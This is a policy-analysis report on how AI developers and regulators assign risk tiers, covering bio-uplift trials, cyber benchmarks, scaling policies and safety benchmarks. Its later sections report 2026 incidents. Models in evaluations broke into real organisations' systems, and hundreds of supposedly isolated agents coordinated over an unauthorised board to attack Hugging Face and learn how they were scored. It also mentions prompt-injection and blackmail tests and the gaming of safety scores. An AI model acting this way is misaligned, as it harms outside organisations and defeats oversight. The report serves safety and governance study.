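| RAND, described by Gupta and colleagues | 15 teams planning biological attacks, with models from summer 2023 | No significant difference in how viable the plans were | p = 0.64 |
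| OpenAI, described by Chan and colleagues | 100 people answering questions on biological threats, with GPT-4 | At most a mild gain in accuracy | Not statistically significant |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices on computer-based biology tasks | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | 95% interval for the ratio 0.24 to 2.62 |
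| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts planning attacks in four domains | Material uplift in the radiological domain only | 5% significance level, corrected for multiple tests |

These results don't form a trend, because the tasks, users and measures all differ. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the estimates directly.

Some developers have started to compare a new model with an existing one instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the existing Kimi K3. This is a reasonable way to estimate the extra risk from releasing Beam, but it only shows which model helps more. If they help equally, both could be harmless or both could be well above a danger threshold.

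### Cyber exercises and real systems

Cyber capability is easier to test directly than biological capability because testers can check whether a program has broken into a system, though most tests are still exercises. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the field, describes ExploitGym, in which an AI agent receives an input that triggers a software flaw and must build a working attack. The two best results were 157 and 120 successes out of 898, or about 17% and 13%. The review also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50% over two years.

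Small changes in an exercise can matter more than the choice of model. In an older study that Siddik cites, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known, serious flaws when given a description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions, even though its general score hadn't changed.

In 2026, several models broke into real systems during tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models reached real organisations' systems after being told they were in an offline simulation, and it had disclosed a fourth by September.

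A model that fails most exercises can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into each system it tries, and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An average benchmark score doesn't measure how many attempts an attacker makes, how well defended the targets are or how much damage one break-in would do.

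The incidents show that some models can break into some real systems, but not how often they would succeed. Nobody has published the number of comparable attempts that failed, and OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its public products. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools to help with cyberattacks. That doesn't show how much the tools add to what skilled attackers could already do.

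It also isn't clear how much models with similar general scores differ in cyber skill, because there doesn't seem to be a published study that compares them. The best two ExploitGym results differ by 37 successes, more than chance would usually produce, but the test didn't match the models on general ability. Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.86 is for multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, not for attacks, and comes from much weaker models. Differences in cyber skill seem likely, since recent Claude models are better at software engineering than their general scores predict, which helps in finding and exploiting flaws. A regulator choosing between two leading models with the same general score would have to test their cyber skills separately.

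## How developers assign risk levels to their own models

A developer can judge a model's danger better than a regulator who has only a compute figure or a general score, because the developer has the finished model, staff to test it and usually a version without safety training. The largest developers use these advantages to judge each hazard separately, and they mostly describe their thresholds in words. They still use single numbers at several points, most often to decide when to start testing.

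### From trigger to level

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out four steps in order: a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive assessment, a decision about the model's capabilities, and a decision about safeguards.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff began with a less demanding preliminary assessment of whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. A model qualified if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), or if six months of post-training improvements had built up. Either condition started the comprehensive assessment, in which specialists ran harder tests, looked for ways to misuse the model and wrote up the case that it had or had not reached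 a threshold. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" then made the decision.

Other developers once used similar multiples. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer reaches a multiple of k after

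12 × ln(k) / ln(9) months,

which is about 4 months for OpenAI's multiple, 8 for Anthropic's and 10 for Google DeepMind's.

This is a sensible use of a crude number, because a false alarm takes up only some weeks of testers' time, and the time limits catch improvements that barely add to compute, such as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. This buffer depended on a reliable forecast of how hazardous skills grow with scale, which nobody had. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that its tests in one field were never designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one confidently. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024.

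Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold compute trigger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, regardless of changes in compute. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research. Staff now compare models using their own judgement instead of a compute multiple.

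xAI (2026) promises a full assessment at least once a year in its current framework. It may run smaller ones when it updates a model, after a serious incident, when it builds the model more deeply into its own systems, or when it has reason to think the risk is no longer acceptable.

Test results can also trigger further testing. OpenAI runs automated evaluations first and follows them with slower "deep dives". Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" on its own tests, below the level of ability it is worried about, and gives any model that reaches it a closer review. Both companies use scores to trigger closer evaluation, but people decide the outcome.

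### Fixed scores at Magic and xAI

Two smaller developers went further and published numbers that anyone could check.

In July 2024, Magic, a US start-up that builds coding models, adopted a policy based on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. If one of its models scored above 50%, the company would have to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards before releasing the model or developing it much further. Magic reasoned that it could wait until its models were close to the best public ones, because models that trailed those were unlikely to create a new danger.

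Magic therefore used one coding score as a proxy for every hazard. The general capability factor makes that less odd than it sounds, but the threshold was soon outdated. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a free 14-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, that scored 53% on LiveCodeBench. The benchmark adds new problems over time, so results from different months aren't strictly comparable. Even so, within six months of Magic choosing a score to mark the approach to the frontier, a model that runs on a good home computer could reach it.

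xAI's numbers measured something else. Its framework of August 2025 set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when someone presses it to. Both are measures of behaviour. A model that knew nothing about biology would meet the first condition easily, and so would an expert model that reliably refused.

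xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning switched on. Both met the limit, though with 1,000 questions the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the second result can't be told apart from a failure. The limit was also generous, since a model that lied in 49 tests out of 100 could still go out. But an outsider could see all of this, because xAI had published both the limit and the result.

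xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 contains neither limit. The company still uses benchmarks for each hazard and still refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, but it gives no figures for them. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. That is a better description of how to assess a model, and it gives outsiders much less to hold the company to.

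### Thresholds written in words

The three largest developers never relied on a published score for their main thresholds. The table paraphrases two of them for each company.

*Capability thresholds in three frameworks*

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation |
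| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | Meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or could automate any Google team working on AI at similar cost |

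These definitions relate to the danger much more directly than compute or a benchmark average does, but "significantly" and "meaningfully" have no agreed size. The baseline matters just as much. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses those of 2023. A novice could already do a little more with the 2023 tools, so the same model gives slightly less uplift by Anthropic's measure.

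Developers also list different hazards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy doesn't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core list, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

Some of the definitions include numbers. Anthropic counts a cost as competitive if it is within a factor of five. OpenAI has a higher "Critical" level for AI research, which a model can reach by, for example, producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. None of these numbers is a score that a tester can read off a finished model.

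Outside reviewers want these frameworks to be more quantitative. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a quantitative risk tolerance or specified a capability level at which they would pause development.

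A risk tolerance is a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that our model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people". xAI's old limit of 1 in 20 was only a benchmark cut-off, because it didn't connect the answer rate to any amount of harm. To use a risk tolerance, a developer would have to estimate how many people try to misuse its model, how much the model helps them and how often they succeed. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records for this, but AI developers have only a few trials, with results as uncertain as those of Hong and colleagues. A developer could still publish its best estimate with a range, which would at least show how much risk it thinks it is accepting.

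Anthropic abandoned fixed tests in October 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold. It also argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic goes further in version 3.4, saying that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

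This seems right about the tests, given what happened to Magic's, but it means that the company interprets its own threshold after seeing the results. Gupta and colleagues used a numerical uplift threshold at Amazon, which is a middle ground because it applied to a trial with people and wasn't tied to any one benchmark.

### The doubling test in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic dropped fixed tests but kept one threshold that depends on a number. This threshold's definition is in force because Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

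The AI research threshold has two routes. Replacing the company's researchers is one. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
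- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly gain because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year. The 2025 policy had a similar definition but a much higher baseline of about 35-fold a year, which made the doubled figure roughly 1,000-fold.

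Anthropic measures aggregate capabilities with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The system card published with Claude Opus 5 has a section on the index's trajectory. One way for a model to reach the company's most serious tier therefore depends on the general capability factor. The test is how fast the score is rising, so a model could have a very high score and not meet it.

The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 measuring how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed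 the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

That interval covers a wide range of gains in effective scale. If the baseline is a ninefold gain per year and the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective scale, a year at 1.5 times the old pace brings a 27-fold gain, 1.9 times brings 65-fold, and 2.8 times brings about 470-fold. The threshold, an 81-fold gain, falls within this range, so no reading of the index could have settled whether Anthropic was above or below it.

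The index also can't show why progress sped up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check the estimate.

Anthropic's own position moved during the year:

- **April.** Claude Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted. Anthropic attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research and judged that the threshold had not been met.
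- **August.** The company's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR worked out 1.97 from one of its indicators.
- **9 November.** Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.
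- **10 November.** In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which based the decision on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Outsiders who looked at the same definition disagreed too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

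Anthropic relied on forecasts to treat the only numerical threshold as met, when the best outside estimate was slightly under two. There is a good reason to allow this, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time a benchmark trend shows it, and a company that waited for proof would always act late. But the forecasts are private, and the filing omits the models' names and how much acceleration Anthropic expects.

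The definition is also odd because a doubling in pace describes a company's research, while a tier is supposed to contain models. Version 3.4 calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers such a model. After 10 November the company had met the threshold, but it had said that its newest released model had not.

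Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where overall progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. The company says the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

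### What settled five decisions

The doubling test is unusual because most decisions about a model concern weapons or cyberattacks and are based on a mixture of tests, trials and opinion.

*Five decisions from 2025 and 2026*

| Model | Level the developer assigned | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, as a precaution | A trial in which people planning to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with the model and 25% with only the internet |
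| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | "High" for biology and chemistry, as a precaution | No definitive evidence that it could help novices cause severe harm, but too much ability for OpenAI to dismiss the risk |
| Code World Model (Meta, September 2025) | "Moderate", so Meta released its parameters for download | Hazard tests showed no added risk compared with open models already available |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, November 2025) | Below every critical level | Failure on the hardest cyber exercises, and biology answers too incomplete to help much |
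| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Safeguards for the lower biology threshold, with the higher one not met | Experts' criticism of its scientific judgement, and a trial in which every plan had critical flaws |

A few scores would certainly have been enough to place Code World Model at the same risk level. Meta compared the 32-billion-parameter coding model with open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its hazard results did not stand out from theirs, as anyone would have expected from its size and general scores.

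The weakness of that decision is that Meta asked whether the model added to existing risks, which depends on what other companies have released. If each developer reasons this way, every release raises the baseline for the next one, and a dangerous model can be judged acceptable because a similar one is already out. Anthropic's policy allows the same kind of argument but makes it harder to use. When the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report in addition to the chief executive.

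Comparing a model with a developer's own stronger models is safer, because the developer has already tested those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 begins its risk assessment by noting that the model doesn't advance the company's frontier beyond its larger models. Anthropic still tested the model, but a general ranking of its models had already determined much of the assessment.

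Claude Opus 4 is harder to classify with a rule based on scores. Anthropic released it on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model that stayed under the ordinary safeguards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and Opus 4 scored 72.5%. On GPQA-diamond, the science questions used in the EU study, Sonnet 4 scored 75.4% and Opus 4 scored 79.6%. Judged by the software test, the two models would have been in the same tier. A cut-off on the science test could have separated them, but only if it fell within the gap of about four points between their scores.

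The planning trial separated Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 much more clearly. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, which was 1.7 times the internet group's score, compared with 2.5 times for people with Opus 4. Even so, Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, only that it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. The groups were small, and each score had a margin of more than ten percentage points.

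OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent, which gave a model its own browser and computer, rested on similar reasoning. The company had been warning since February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI could have inferred from general scores that this threshold was near and that its strongest new system was the most likely to cross it, but not which release to treat as the first to do so.

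Gemini 3 Pro's risk level depended on which test Google DeepMind used. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the company's older set of cyber exercises, enough to pass the alert threshold. On a newer, harder set, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. A rule based on the first set would have put the model in a higher tier. Google DeepMind treated the alert as a reason to investigate further and concluded that the model was below the critical level. That was probably correct, but someone had to decide that the harder set was the better guide, and that set did not exist when the company first wrote down its threshold.

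Scores and judgement differ most for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was the first to nearly match leading experts in an exercise on designing biological sequences, and it did well on almost all the automated tests of knowledge about known weapons. The exception was a test of getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks, on which it did worse than two of Anthropic's less capable models. A regulator using only the scores might well have put it in the top tier for biology.

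Anthropic's experts found the model much less impressive at original work. They reported that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. In the planning trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Neither they nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts in the field consistently did. These results are good evidence that the model couldn't replace such experts, and no benchmark average includes them.

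The same case shows how much a threshold defined in words depends on interpretation. At that time, the higher biology threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" a well-supported team build weapons far worse than past catastrophes. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, this already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make such teams more productive in a general way. It said that this reading missed the point and that it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May 2026. The threshold now requires a model to substitute for rare expertise of the kind that perhaps a few hundred specialists have.

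The new wording is clearer, and Anthropic had explained the problem openly. But the company changed its definition after a model had arguably met the old one, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it clarified the definition or relaxed it. Anthropic applied the new definition to Claude Mythos 5.1 that September and again found that the model fell short, "with some uncertainty".

### When tests can no longer rule a capability out

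Most hazard tests are useful mainly when a model fails them. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through making one, but a model that can answer them may or may not be dangerous. These tests therefore lose their value as models improve.

A test for dangerous models can quickly become less informative as more harmless models pass it. In a hypothetical example, one model in ten is dangerous, and every dangerous model passes the test. At first, 30% of harmless models also pass. The developer can then clear the 63% of all models that fail, and a model that passes has a 27% chance of being dangerous. A few years later, 95% of harmless models pass. Fewer than 5% of all models now fail, and a model that passes has a 10.5% chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 10% the developer would have assumed without testing.

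By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to show that a model couldn't do the job of a junior AI researcher. To decide whether the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. If those 16 were a random sample, as many as 17% of the staff could still have thought otherwise. The 16 respondents could also all have been wrong, and they were judging their own employer's model. Anthropic wrote that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

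METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. By April, in its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic was relying on trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it called "inherently subjective".

A developer whose test has saturated can build a harder one, as Google DeepMind did for cyber skills, but the new test will saturate as well. It can run trials with people, which are slow and often inconclusive. Or it can assume the model has reached the higher risk level and apply the stronger safeguards without proof. Anthropic did that with Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did it again in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached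 that level.

Assuming the worst is a reasonable response to a saturated test, but it changes what decides the tier. Once a developer has built safeguards and applied them to one model, it has little reason to withhold them from a stronger one. Anthropic says it may go into less detail on whether a model has passed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. It found it hard to be confident that Mythos Preview passed the lower biology threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. The working rule then becomes close to "at least as capable as the first model we were worried about", which a developer can check almost as well with a general benchmark score as with a biology test. In practice, the written threshold for this lower tier therefore partly reduces to general capability.

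Developers have found it easier to assume the worst about a model when doing so required little of them. The safeguards for the lower biology tier were ready when Anthropic and OpenAI needed them. Higher tiers require much more. For its AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security that could withstand the best-resourced attackers, and says it can't commit to meeting such recommendations alone. When its tests for this threshold saturated, Anthropic relied on surveys, trends and expert opinion to keep Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview below it, rather than assuming the worst.

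In between, Anthropic did take one precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had passed the threshold that required one. This promise depended on a comparison of general capability and required a written argument, which was a small burden on the company.

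## What the proxies miss about behaviour, access and safeguards

Developers' risk levels mostly describe what a model can do. Whether that ability leads to harm also depends on how the model behaves, who can use it and what safeguards prevent misuse, and all three can change while training compute and benchmark scores stay the same.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

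Fable and Mythos share the same parameters, so they have the same training compute and parameter count. Any tiers based on those numbers would therefore put both models in the same tier. Their general benchmark scores should be close too, because the extra safeguards cover only a few subjects.

Safeguards can hide a model's cyber capabilities from testers. Anthropic's system card for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a two-stage filter. The first stage screens all traffic for anything related to hacking by reading the model's internal activity. A second model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. The filters triggered consistently in every cyber test of Fable 5.1, so it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1, which has the same parameters but was tested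 with the safeguards off, had the strongest overall cyber results of any model Anthropic had released. A regulator who tested only the public product could have put those parameters in a lower cyber tier.

*How the risk compares between the two products*

| What could go wrong | Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the public gets help with a cyberattack or biological weapon | Much less likely with Fable than with an unfiltered version | The filters block most such requests |
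| A vetted user misuses the model | More serious with Mythos | Mythos has looser safeguards in the user's field |
| Someone steals the parameters | Same | A thief can run the model without the filters |
| The model does something harmful that nobody asked for | Similar | The parameters are the same, though Fable's filters might block some of these actions |
| The model causes harm while Anthropic's own staff use it | Same | This doesn't depend on which product customers buy |

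The fourth row follows Anthropic's reasoning. When Anthropic released the first versions in June, it tested the behaviour of Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model was the same.

It isn't obvious whether Fable or Mythos carries more risk of misuse. As a made-up example, suppose Fable has 10 million users, ten of whom want to carry out a cyberattack, and its filters stop 99% of attempts. If each of the ten tries once, the expected number who get through is 0.1. If they each make 100 independent attempts, each has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so about six will. Mythos might have 5,000 vetted users and no attackers among them, but an attacker who did get in would face fewer obstacles. The comparison depends on how good the vetting is, how well the filters work and how soon Anthropic bans someone who keeps trying. Anthropic describes bypassing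 its cyber filters as extremely difficult, though not impossible.

Better safeguards can also widen access to a more capable model. Anthropic at first considered Mythos-level models so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and let only a handful of organisations use them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later it released Fable 5 to the public, which was more capable than any of its earlier releases. A capability tier would have shown no reduction in risk over those months. In one sense that would have been correct, because anyone who stole the new model would have had at least as much ability to work with, but the tier would have missed the change in how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach.

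The EU's rules sensibly keep a model in the upper tier regardless of its safeguards, so Fable's underlying parameters would still have to be protected against theft despite its filters. But the tier doesn't show how much risk remains with the filters in place.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Models with nearly the same general capability score can behave differently. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with heavily overlapping error ranges. In the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1, which did better than Mythos 5. The order also depends on the behaviour tested. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit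 constraints.

Comparisons across developers show much larger differences. In an audit from July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one safety benchmark for AI agents could stand in for another. They ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 of them had usable results on all three of the main benchmarks:

- R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe
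- InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads
- AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

*Four models from the audit, with science scores as their developers reported them*

| Model | GPQA-diamond | Resisted planted instructions | Average share of a harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | 50% | 94% | 58% |
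| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 50% | 31% | 61% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 42% | 88% | 24% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 44% | 81% | 76% |

GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.3 70B have the same science score to the nearest point, but Llama is far easier to hijack. Some of both models' outputs were unusable, but even if all of GPT-4.1-nano's count as failures and all of Llama's as successes, the gap is still 78% to 42%. Nova Lite and Mistral Large have similar scores on science and on planted instructions, but Mistral Large completed about three times as much of the harmful tasks.

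Wang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the three safety scores and two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA-diamond. The first component held 48.7% of the variance, but it is doubtful that this reflects a general safety factor, because two of the five scores measure knowledge and AgentHarm safety pointed in the opposite direction from the other four. The share fell to 40.8% when the researchers used rankings instead of raw scores. With scores shuffled at random, the first component still typically held about 34%, and in a standard check on the rankings, no factor was worth keeping.

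The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22, compared with 0.73 for the capability benchmarks that Epoch AI studied. Wang and colleagues therefore declined to infer a single safety factor, which was the right decision with only 18 models. At an earlier stage, with seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but this rose to 0.02 with 18 models.

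Ability didn't consistently predict good behaviour either. A combined score from the two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, though it's unclear from the data whether the change was real. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions that avoided blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% to 100%.

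The correlation between jailbreak resistance and knowledge was 0.08 in the original group and 0.34 in the larger one. Ren and colleagues found a negative relation in 2024. A regulator therefore can't assume the direction of the relation, let alone its size.

These results seem to conflict with those of Desai and colleagues, who found that scores on tests of "unsafe behavior" were almost as easy to predict from general ability as scores on capability tests. But their "unsafe behavior" tests included WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge and so is closer to a test of ability than of conduct. Wang and colleagues mostly tested what agents did.

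The audit has weaknesses too. Each model ran only once on each benchmark, and none of the tests estimates harm in the real world. AgentHarm also counts an agent as safe if it tries to do something harmful and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the group, had the best AgentHarm result, perhaps at least partly because it couldn't do the tasks.

Still, the differences are large enough to matter for tiers based only on capability. Such tiers might sort GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 3.3 70B correctly by ability, but a company choosing one of them to read its email would learn nothing from the tiers about how easily a stranger could take control of the model. Adding one safety score wouldn't solve this, because the ranking would depend on which behaviour the regulator chose to test.

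Some safety scores are also easy to game. On R-Judge's headline measure, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries similarly that developers' own alignment tests make it hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the tests. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

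### What the 2026 incidents depended on

The 2026 break-ins, in which models under test got into real organisations' systems, show how much can depend on the way people set up a computer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, all in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. Testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's public products, which is standard in such tests.

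A compute or benchmark tier would have given some warning. These were among the leading models of their time, so almost any such tier would have put them near the top, and a reader could have inferred that they might be good at hacking. But the same model would have had the same tier in a properly isolated test, where it could have run the same attack without harming anyone.

Finer capability tiers wouldn't have helped much, because a model well below a developer's top cyber tier can still break into something if it has a connection and a reason to try. Anthropic has two cyber risk tiers, and in September it placed Mythos 5.1, its strongest cyber model, in the lower one, where models still need human input to complete large-scale operations. That description may well be accurate, and the four incidents don't contradict it, since they weren't large-scale operations. One of them, in January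 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model than Mythos 5.1.

The misconfiguration created the opportunity, but the models' behaviour also mattered. Anthropic judged that they had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems around them were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. A more cautious model with the same skills might have stopped.

Anthropic took months to find all four cases. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It didn't find the fourth, the January case, until August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious. Dividing the four incidents by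 these totals wouldn't give a failure rate, because the wider search deliberately included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the first scan flagged only about 2% of the transcripts for signs of internet access.

METR's August investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The 700 or so that joined the attack seem to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time wouldn't measure what hundreds can do together, and no common hazard test checks whether agents will attack an outside company to learn how they are scored.

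METR's president discusses the attack alongside patterns in agent behaviour across the industry in written evidence to a Senate subcommittee, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

In August, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the incidents had made it less certain. The rating changed because of new evidence about how the models behaved, while their compute and benchmark scores stayed the same.

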